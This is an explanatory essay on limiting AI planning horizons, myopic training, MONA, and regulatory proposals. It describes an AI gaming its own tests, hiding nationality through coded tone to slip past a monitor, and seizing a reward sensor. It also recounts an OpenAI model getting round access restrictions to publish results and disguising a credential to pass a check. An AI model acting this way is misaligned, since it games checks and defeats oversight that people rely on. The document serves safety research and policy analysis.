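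The trade is possible because AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network then trains on games played with the improved moves. Jones was surprised that computation during play and during training could replace each other so easily, because he had thought of the former as much cheaper. On reflection, he decided the key difference was that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for all positions.

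Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the player with the highest number won. This suggests that more training may work like more draws, though Jones cautions that the match could be a coincidence.

Repeated training can weaken the best-of-N guarantee even if no decision uses a large budget. Khalaf and colleagues mention several methods that train a model to imitate its own best-of-N choices. Suppose developers start with a source that produces a catastrophic plan once in a million draws, and the score ranks those plans highest. In each round, they train a new model to reproduce the best of 10 plans from the previous one. If the imitation is exact, k rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of 10ᵏ plans from the original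 source. A single draw from the new model, without any search, is catastrophic about 1 per cent of the time after four rounds, 10 per cent after five and 63 per cent after six.

Exact imitation is again an idealisation. In the early rounds, a finite training set may contain none of the rare plans for the model to learn from. But the model can also generalise from similar plans that score nearly as well, so the absence of the rare plans from the data doesn't guarantee that they will stay rare.

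Osogami describes a version of this in agents that keep learning after release. The agent uses a slow planning process to work out how to do a task, then trains a faster process to do it without planning. The planner can then build on what the agent has already learned. The agent's abilities would grow even though the limit on computation per decision stayed the same.

To keep using the Np guarantee, developers would therefore have to measure p again after every round of training, or draw candidates from a fixed earlier model. They would also need to limit the training itself, which is the computation that legal compute thresholds usually count.

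## How planner limits relate to proposals for myopic AI

Training can give an agent distant goals even if it searches very little, so some researchers want to make the training itself short-sighted. In myopic training, the learning algorithm reinforces an action only for its immediate or near-term reward. As with a short planning horizon, they hope the agent will have no reason to give up reward now for a harmful gain later. But "myopic" has several meanings, and a safety argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

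### Three meanings of "myopic"

People call a planner myopic if it looks only a few steps ahead, training myopic if it reinforces only near-term reward, and a trained system myopic if it cares only about the present, however its developers trained it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger co-wrote, calls the last property "myopic cognition". The post says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and that it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

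Each kind of myopia can occur without the other two. TD-MPC2, for example, is myopic only in its planning. It simulates three steps ahead, but its training carries rewards back over a hundred steps or more, and its terminal value makes it choose actions that lead to those later rewards.

For an example of myopic training alone, suppose developers train a chess program by scoring each move immediately with a strong engine's estimate of the chance of winning, without waiting for the result of the game. To score well, the program has to work out where each move leads, so it may learn to search twenty moves ahead and to aim at winning. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text and can still write coherent paragraphs. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training on short episodes can also encourage a model to form goals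 that extend beyond the episode, if developers design the episodes to induce long-term optimisation.

A system has myopic cognition if it cares only about answering the current question. It may still search far ahead, for instance by simulating decades of events to answer a question about the economy in 2050. Its developers may also have trained it to maximise its total reward over a hundred questions. If no answer affects a later question, the system maximises that total by making each answer as good as possible on its own, so this training gives it no reason to care about later questions.

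### Approval-directed agents

An agent that doesn't learn from later rewards has to get its foresight from somewhere else. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that this foresight could come from a person's judgement of each action. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which its human operator, on reflection, would consider a to be a good action.

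Christiano calls the person Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Hugh's ability therefore limits Arthur's decisions, as does Arthur's own.

In return, Christiano expects mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, which Hugh can notice and correct. An agent with a badly specified goal could instead pursue it with all its ability and might hide the problem from its users.

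The ratings still need to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate the detour 0.995 in either case, and the crossing 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses, Arthur takes the detour, because the crossing's expected rating is still 0.99.

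An approval-directed agent doesn't need to look beyond its next action, because the human overseer who rates its actions does that for it. However, the agent might plan in order to predict those ratings, and could acquire goals of its own in the process. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of the calculation.

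### Ngo's objections and the replies

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make agents much harder to train without a clear gain in safety. If an agent sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but one using myopic training has to decide at once whether sending the email was a good idea. To train the Go program AlphaGo myopically, people would have had to understand the advantages of each move, whereas ordinary training required only the result of each game.

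Ngo also pointed out that any set of ratings has an equivalent long-term reward. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's rating of action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. An agent that maximises long-term reward with a discount factor γ will choose the same actions as one that maximises the immediate rating if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over actions a′ of M(s′, a′)

In the six-state tampering environment, suppose the supervisor rates "work" at 1 and "tamper" at 0 in states 0 to 4, and both actions at 1 in state 5. With γ at 0.99, the equivalent reward is 0.01 for working and −0.99 for tampering. An agent that maximises this reward over an unlimited future always works. But if the supervisor rates actions by the total sensor readings they lead to, the ratings equal the scores from an exact value function, and even a one-step agent tampers. On this argument, safety depends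 on the ratings, not the horizon.

Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, replied that he accepted the equivalence and agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. He still defended myopic training because he thought a small error in a long-term reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while a small error in approval ratings is unlikely to.

The tampering environment supports him to some extent. A single wrong reward, the 10 that the sensor reports in state 5, is enough to draw a far-sighted agent there from state 0. An equally wrong rating in state 5 would not affect a one-step agent in state 0. That agent takes control of the sensor only if the supervisor overrates tampering in all five states before state 5. If the supervisor had an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake in each state, the chance of making it in all five would be one in 100,000.

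Ngo answered that such errors are not independent, because they come from the same process. A supervisor who believes tampering is routine maintenance will probably overrate it in every state. He also thought that a supervisor who rates actions by how much they help with a goal will approve of gaining power whenever that helps with the goal.

Ngo described an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, is swayed by the predicted propaganda, and rates the opening higher. Ngo accepted that the supervisor's predictions might be too vague to reproduce the propaganda, but he thought they would then probably be too vague to train a capable agent.

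Shah and Ngo agreed that their main dispute was whether people can rate an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thought they could if the supervisor is more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He also suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole run before rating each action in it. Ngo objected that an agent could then benefit from manipulating the supervisor over several steps, because the supervisor would give a higher rating to every action that contributed to the manipulation.

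### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a test to explain why an agent that cares only about the present might still act as if it cared about the future. Pressing a button gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. The post treats refusing to press as an analogue of deception, since a deceptive AI also gives up reward now for more reward later.

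An agent might refuse because it expects its predecessor to have reasoned in the same way, which the post calls superrationality. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it scores 1 − 10 = −9. If it refuses, its predecessor probably refused too, so it scores 0. The agent therefore refuses, even though it cares only about its own episode.

Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent that exists after step 1,000. An agent expects to lose by pressing if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000. An AI that is unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for the same reason.

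An agent could also have the short-term goal of not pressing the button. The post points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

An explicit planner handles superrationality better than a system whose reasoning is hidden. It simulates both actions from the same current state, so any inherited penalty is the same in both, and pressing scores 1 point more than not pressing. The post proposes giving agents a "dumb decision theory" that ignores links between their choices and those of similar agents.

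However, a learned world model can restore the link. Suppose an agent presses the button in 100 consecutive episodes, leaves it alone for the next 100, and keeps alternating. Its average score is −8.9 in episodes where it presses and −0.1 in episodes where it doesn't. A model fitted only to these averages would predict that pressing loses points immediately. If the agent instead decided at random in each episode, the averages would be −4 with pressing and −5 without, correctly showing that pressing gains 1 point.

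The training process can also select for long-term behaviour. In population-based training, developers run many copies of a learner and regularly replace the worst performers with variants of the best. A copy that always presses scores −9 in every episode after its first, while one that never presses scores 0. The developers therefore keep the copies that never press, even though each copy's own learning rule uses only the current episode.

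David Krueger and colleagues studied such effects in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In a discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, one commenter cites their prisoner's dilemma test, which links separate episodes to reveal hidden long-term behaviour. Another draws on their work to argue that the level of selection matters. This commenter expects updates to individual actions to favour defection, while selection among whole policies produces some cooperation between episodes.

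The same problem could affect a planner with a short horizon. If developers choose its search depth, discount factor or terminal value by comparing total scores over long runs, they will favour settings that take later rewards into account. To keep the horizon short, they have to exclude those settings from the tuning or ignore later rewards when comparing results.

### MONA's objective and theorem

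MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a method for training agents that combines one-step learning with ratings from a far-sighted overseer. At step i, the policy π chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up the rewards from all later steps. The approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule or a model of human preferences, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

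Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. By an earlier theorem, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for the decision.

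1. Under ordinary training, every later reward counts. The action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to each later reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of these states and rewards.
2. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current action count. The action affects the state it produces, and that state affects both of them. The agent has an incentive to control that state and those two rewards.
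3. Later rewards do not count for the current action, and no arrow leads from a later state or reward to one that does. The agent therefore has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

The agent's action can still affect its reward through the overseer's approval, so the agent has an incentive to influence the overseer. It might make a harmful action look as if it will turn out well. It no longer has an incentive to prepare a deception that would earn approval only for a later action. The theorem describes the incentives in the training objective, but a trained model can still have goals from other sources.

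If the overseer's approval equals the expected future reward of an optimal policy, MONA is optimal for the reward as written, as is a one-step planner with an exact value function. In the tampering environment, such approval would lead the agent to tamper. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action helps with the intended task, rather than simply predict how much reward it will bring.

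### The test-writing experiment

To test MONA on language models, the DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on a two-step programming task. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program and was rewarded mainly for the share of its own tests that the program passed. A separate copy of Gemini rated the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how thoroughly they covered the problem.

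Ordinary training rewarded the tests for the program that followed as well as for their own rating, while MONA rewarded them only for their own rating. The two methods otherwise used the same feedback. The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that it would start with room to improve, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how it learned.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, it usually repeated one test and wrote a program that returned a fixed value. The reward subtracted 0.002 per character, so "return A" scored 0.016 more than "return sorted(A)", which would have solved the problem.

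Over ten runs of each method, models trained the ordinary way earned more of the measured reward, but models trained with MONA wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both kinds of model tried strategies that involved writing trivial tests, but only ordinary training reinforced those strategies.

In this experiment, MONA removed the extra reward for tests that made the program easy to write, but it did not penalise trivial tests, since a trivial test can be valid and correct. The model presumably kept writing varied tests because it had learned to do so before the experiment. If simple tests were more likely to be correct, one-step training could favour them too, so an overseer would ideally also rate coverage.

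Like any cutoff, MONA does not prevent one-step exploits. When writing the program, the model could still check for each test input and return the expected answer without solving the problem. However, Farquhar and colleagues think such exploits are often easier to detect than ones that take several steps.

### The loan experiment

The loan experiment has the two steps described earlier: a summary that must leave out the applicant's nationality, and a decision based only on that summary. Judging by whether income exceeded expenses gave the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, while judging by nationality always did, because the researchers gave the label "Welsh" to every applicant who should be accepted and "English" to every applicant who should be rejected.

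A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1 point. The highest average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Another copy of Gemini read each summary and subtracted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality.

Under both methods, the model quickly learned to avoid the penalty, but its score rose above 0.4 with ordinary training and reached roughly 0.4 with MONA. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the score of the model with ordinary training and did not affect the score of the model trained with MONA.

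The model with ordinary training had been signalling nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one comparison, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. It also sometimes made an application look weak by pointing out that it lacked a credit history. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still signalled nationality through tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

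To test whether the two steps were cooperating, the researchers gave the summaries to a version of Gemini without the extra training and asked it to decide. With summaries from early in ordinary training, it did nearly as well as the trained model, so those summaries relied on associations that Gemini already had. Later in training, the trained model did much better than the untrained one with its own summaries, which suggests that it had learned a code. The exploit therefore needed only one step at first and came to depend on both later.

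The researchers designed these two-step experiments to contain a particular exploit, so the results show little about how often such exploits arise in ordinary use. A third experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to show that they could pay a lot, but they went back to competing under ordinary training, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to problems with the learning set-up.

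### Ratings that depend on outcomes

Reward hacking returned in the loan variant described earlier, where the approval for a summary depended on a frozen model's decision. In terms of the theorem, this dependence adds a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. The agent then has an incentive to influence the decision, even though its training is still one-step.

The result supports Ngo's view, in his dispute with Shah, that letting the supervisor see what happens before rating an action brings back the incentive for multi-step exploits. Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind later ruled out using observed outcomes when they defined MONA's approval reward.

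Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce a rating, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer rates an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high reward from an exploit without revealing the exploit |
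| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Rewards any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Has no advantage over ordinary training |

They expect that the best choice will often be to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues. They leave comparing the options in a realistic setting to later work.

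Heath began such a comparison with his learned approval ratings in Camera Dropbox. One model predicts the chance that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, another predicts the chance that it belongs to reward hacking, and the approval is the difference between the two.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for overseers who can't recognise reward hacking, which is one of its main attractions. Heath's set-up loses this advantage because its overseer learns from examples of reward hacking, so his results are more relevant to exploits that people already know about.

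### A planner that uses approval as its terminal value

MONA can also look more than one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues give a formula for an M-step version, which adds the immediate rewards from step i to step i + M, then adds the approval for the step after that:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γrᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹrᴵ(sᵢ₊ᴹ, aᵢ₊ᴹ) + rᴬ(sᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁, aᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁)

If M is 2 and the current step is numbered 0, M-step MONA maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + rᴬ(s₃, a₃). A three-step planner with terminal value V scores a plan as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃). These expressions are equal if γ³V(s₃) equals the overseer's rating of the action the agent would take next in state s₃. So a planner that simulates a few steps and uses an overseer's approval as its terminal value maximises the same quantity as M-step MONA.

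The formula counts M + 1 immediate rewards, so M = 2 corresponds to a search depth of three. In the Camera Dropbox experiments, however, M = 1 means that the agent counts one reward. The researchers also added the approval to the reward at every step in those experiments, which gives the same objective as one-step MONA when M is 1 but a different one when M is larger. Suppose an agent can finish a task for a reward of 1 or wait for ten steps in a state that the overseer rates at 0.9. Waiting scores 9 if approval counts at every step, but 0.9 if it counts only at the end, in which case the agent finishes the task.

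In the tampering environment, a three-step planner with γ at 1 might have an overseer who can't recognise tampering and rates every state the same. The terminal value then doesn't affect the planner's choice, so it behaves as if it had a hard cutoff of three steps, and in state 0 it chooses to work. If the overseer is instead impressed by the high sensor readings and rates state 5 far above the others, the planner will tamper from state 2, because it can reach state 5 in three actions. From state 0 it still works, because it can't reach state 5 within three steps and gains nothing by getting closer.

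If the developers never refit the ratings to later rewards, the high rating for state 5 doesn't spread back to state 0 as an ordinary learned value would. But an overseer who sees a useful purpose in each early stage could still lead the planner to state 5 by rating each stage above the one before.

A planner that simulates several steps has more incentives than one-step MONA. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, it has an incentive to control every state and reward within its window, as well as the final approval. For example, suppose it can spend one step persuading the overseer, giving up 1 point of reward, and the overseer will then rate everything 5 points higher. If the planner predicts the overseer's rating at the end of the plan, persuasion gains it a net 4 points.

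Developers can remove this incentive by scoring plans with a copy of the overseer's ratings that is fixed before the planner starts. Persuading the overseer then lowers a plan's score by 1, because changing the real overseer's mind doesn't change the copy. The planner can still find a plan that the copy scores incorrectly.

A fixed copy also doesn't prevent manipulation in a single step, such as writing a message that makes a bad action sound sensible. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses decoupling the overseer's judgement from the action, so that the agent can't affect the person who rates it. But the overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it, and any of that information could be persuasive. In Ngo's example of the novel, an overseer who doesn't read the propaganda is safe from it but is less able to judge the novel.

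An explicit planner has the advantage that its horizon is a number in its code. An inspector can read the search depth, check that the planner stops there, and look at the chosen plan before the planner acts. A network trained with MONA has no such setting. Although MONA rewards the network one step at a time, it may have learned to plan much further ahead, and behavioural tests may not reveal this.

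The inspector also has to check the planner's learned parts. If the approval comes from a network that developers trained on long-term rewards, that network is an ordinary value function. TD-MPC2 takes some of its candidate plans from a learned policy, which could favour the early stages of a long scheme even when the scores give the scheme no advantage. The most obvious case is a tie between plans, where a policy that proposes only one of the tied plans effectively determines which of them the planner picks.

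Approval also works differently when a planner uses it. In one-step MONA, the overseer rates an action before anyone sees its results. A planner that uses approval as its terminal value applies the rating to a state that its own plan reached in a simulation. This resembles the option in the table where the agent finishes the task in a simulator, though here the simulation stops after a few steps. The longer the simulation, the more the rating depends on outcomes that the agent has chosen and the overseer might misunderstand.

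A short horizon and careful ratings can't remove goals that a system already has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers have given a model a lasting "character", it may pursue exploits that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. A planner built around a pretrained language model could have the same problem. If the model suggests the plans, predicts their results and estimates the overseer's approval, its goals could influence all three, even in a one-step search.

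## What such limits cost, and proposals to require them

A limit that keeps a planner from finding harmful plans also keeps it from finding some useful ones. Developers may accept the limit voluntarily if this loss is small, but may accept a larger loss only when the law requires it. Regulators would then need a way to check compliance.

### Google DeepMind's view of the costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match or outperform the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Among other measures, it discusses designs that restrict how hard an agent optimises, in the hope that a reward flaw missed during training would do less damage.

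One option is to make the agent optimise less strongly at everything. Examples are Taylor's quantilizer and the "satisficer", which takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. Both rely on exploits taking more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance, because this approach restricts all of the agent's planning equally.

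They give no figures, and the loss in performance must vary from task to task. Suppose a quantilizer picks at random from the top 1 per cent of a source's plans and ranks them correctly. If one plan in 50 solves the task, everything in the top 1 per cent solves it, so the quantilizer always succeeds. If only one plan in a million solves it, the quantilizer succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The loss is therefore greatest on tasks the source almost never solves, which are the tasks people most want a planner for.

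Shah and colleagues are more favourable to a limited planning horizon, by which they mean myopic training. They argue that it doesn't hinder performance over shorter periods. A naive version could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many uses, so they suggest adding approval from an overseer. MONA does this, with some loss of measured reward.

They think people could give useful approval even to a system more capable than themselves. A programmer can often see that a test covers an important case even if they hadn't thought of writing it. They expect an overseer in the test-writing experiment to give trivial tests low ratings simply because such tests don't look useful. But that experiment's ratings left out coverage, so they don't support this claim.

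Shah, Farquhar and Varma worked on both papers, so the favourable judgement comes partly from the method's own designers. The DeepMind paper also acknowledges that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval ratings. The judgement is about training, so it does not support capping search depth alone, which can reduce performance without shortening the horizon of the agent's learned values.

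The paper also recommends "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system carries out well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources. It argues that this sacrifices little, because work such as finding cures for diseases needs deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. The main drawback is that people have to assign the tasks and take in more information.

### Whether short-horizon systems could do enough

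The drawbacks of these limits also matter less if short-horizon systems can do the work that people most need. Carlsmith argues that such systems could do much of the research on making AI safe. A model could write papers under supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in code or test another system's security. None of these tasks seems to require long-term goals.

Carlsmith accepts that people will want systems that pursue long-term goals, such as a company's profit over the next year. Even safety training encourages such goals, because a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb whether it will go off tomorrow or in ten years. A system that cared only about the current conversation would have no reason of its own to treat a bomb that will go off in ten years as harmful. Carlsmith suggests that people could guard against such delayed effects by working out the consequences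 of a system's proposals themselves.

AI safety researchers including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that some of the necessary tasks may be both long-term and beyond human ability. The usual example is a "pivotal act", an intervention that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If only a powerful AI that optimises for long-term results could carry out such an act, short-horizon systems would not be enough.

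Carlsmith replies that people can often recognise a good plan they could not have produced. Suppose someone wants to legally and ethically make a billion dollars by the end of next year but doesn't know how. They ask an AI system that cares only about the reward they give it for each suggestion. If they can tell which suggestions are good, the system earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the money. The plan then extends over a year, although the system's own goal does not. If they judge badly, Carlsmith expects them to get plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover.

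The reply assumes that people can judge each step and that the system can't seize control of its reward. The first assumption is close to the point on which Ngo and Shah disagreed. Carlsmith also lists several remaining worries:

- Some essential tasks may be too hard for people to check.
- Developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
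- Systems trained directly on long-term goals may perform better.

He considers all of these fair, and thinks people might well train long-horizon systems even if short-horizon ones could do the work. A developer that trained only short-horizon ones could then fall behind competitors, which is one reason to consider rules that apply to everyone.

### Restricting long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes controls on "long-term planning agents". The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Cohen was a research fellow, describes these agents in its 2024 summary of the article as advanced AI systems that can think and act strategically over long periods.

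This description is about what a system can do, not how many steps it simulates. A planner that simulates three steps but estimates long-term value accurately could meet it, while one that simulates 20 steps and assigns zero value to everything after them might not.

Cohen and colleagues would ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They also want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. They prefer a ban to testing because a realistic test of whether an agent would escape human control might give it the chance to do so. An agent that recognised the test could also behave well until it was over.

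The proposal still needs a way to identify a dangerous agent before anyone builds it. Cohen and colleagues would count a system as dangerously capable if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. As Osogami points out, they suggest only one specific measure, training compute, and do not say how much is too much. The planning horizon determines which kind of agent the rule covers, but the threshold for dangerous capability would depend on compute.

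### What the EU code covers

The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act.

The code's safety chapter requires developers who sign it to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Long-horizon planning is not one of these risks but would come under model capabilities, which the code treats as a source of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists two other sources in the code, a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances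 (what its tools and access allow it to do).

The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also calls for developers to consider the computing resources available when the model is in use. It gives run-time computation as one possible trigger for extra evaluations. Neither provision caps that computation.

The experts who led the drafting warn that the 10²⁵ threshold is becoming less selective. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

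### Limiting autonomous actions

Osogami would keep training-compute thresholds but considers them insufficient, because an agent can gain much of its ability from computation at run time. In a position paper, he proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. He assumes developers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. But nobody can be certain that thousands or millions of individually acceptable actions are safe together.

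In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T−1 actions carries very low risk. If it has not finished after T actions, it stops or consults a person. Osogami compares this to allowing models trained with 10²⁵ operations because models trained with 10²⁴ have proved safe. The rule requires a record of the agent's actions but not of the state of the world, which nobody can fully observe.

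A developer would submit three things to the regulator:

- a description of the actions the agent may take on its own
- the limit, with an explanation of how the developer counts actions
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

The count of an agent's actions might include requests to outside services and contact with people, but not the words it generates while reasoning. If agents pass work to one another, the limit would apply to their combined actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without coordinating.

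The tampering environment shows how the step from T−1 to T can fail. From state 0, the agent needs five "tamper" actions to gain control of the sensor, so tests of four-action sequences would find nothing wrong. The evidence would also be hard to collect, because an agent with ten permitted actions has 10 billion possible sequences of ten, and testers could try only a sample.

A limit of four actions would help only if the human review is effective. If a reviewer finds the agent in state 4 and returns it to state 0, the agent never controls the sensor. But if the reviewer approves another four actions, the agent's next action can complete the takeover. The limit restricts what the agent can do between reviews but not how far ahead it plans, so the agent can choose its first four actions to prepare for the next four.

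In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) make a related proposal to directly measure and control the agency of systems built on large language models, as a property separate from their intelligence.

### How a regulator could check each limit

An inspector can read some of these limits from the agent's settings but has to infer others from its training and behavior.

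| Limit | What an inspector could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search depth or compute budget | Settings, code and usage logs | Learned values or more training can replace search |
| Hard cutoff with a terminal value of zero | The code that scores plans | One step may last a long time |
| Discount factor | Settings used in training and planning | A large enough reward outweighs the discount |
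| Horizon of a learned value function | Training records and the agent's choices in tests | The agent may value distant outcomes in situations nobody tested |
| Myopic training | Training code and records of which outcomes affected updates | The model may have goals from earlier training |
| Number of autonomous actions | A log kept outside the agent's control | Programs it started may keep running |

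An inspector could roughly estimate how far ahead an agent's value function looks by offering the agent a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, then varying the delay and the size of the rewards. Suppose the choice is between 1 point now and 3 points after 100 steps. If the agent has learned accurate values at a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.1 points now, so the agent waits. With a discount factor of 0.6 or a hard cutoff of 50 steps, it takes the single point.

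Such a test can fail to detect a long planning horizon. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 may take the single point because it has not yet learned the value of waiting in an unfamiliar test. The tampering agent looked equally short-sighted early in training. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of a short horizon than failing it is of a long one.

Inspectors could in principle examine the network itself, but Shah and colleagues consider interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, far too unreliable to be a major part of the case that a model is safe. Training records would be more useful. If the developers used a separate value estimate for each horizon, as De Asis and colleagues describe, the records could show that no reward beyond a certain step ever affected those estimates.

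If a language-model agent has no explicit planner, an inspector can measure how many actions it takes, how long it runs and how much text it generates, but none of these measurements shows how far ahead it is planning.

Even a limit that an inspector has fully verified may not exclude a particular kind of exploit. Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot straightforwardly prove that a short training horizon rules out any given class of reward hacking, because an agent can reach exploits by accident.

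### OpenAI's response to a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company dealt with misbehaviour by a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

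In one evaluation, the model was instructed to share its results only within the company, but it got around restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly. It took about an hour to find a way out. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. On another occasion, it disguised a login credential to get past an automated check.

OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Osogami had given the same reason for limiting sequences. But OpenAI's main response was to change how it tested, trained and supervised the model. It paused internal use and made four changes:

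- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, which its models had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI did not publish detection rates and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

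A half-hour limit on unsupervised work would probably have interrupted the model before it got around the access restrictions, but it would also have interrupted the long tasks OpenAI built the model for. A shorter planning horizon might not have helped, because a model can work for an hour by making one short-sighted attempt after another. The monitor can work even if nobody knows the model's planning horizon, but it has to detect a harmful sequence of actions before the harm is done.

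OpenAI later announced further work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI warns that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. A regulator that checked an agent's limits only when the agent went on sale would miss this period of internal development and testing.
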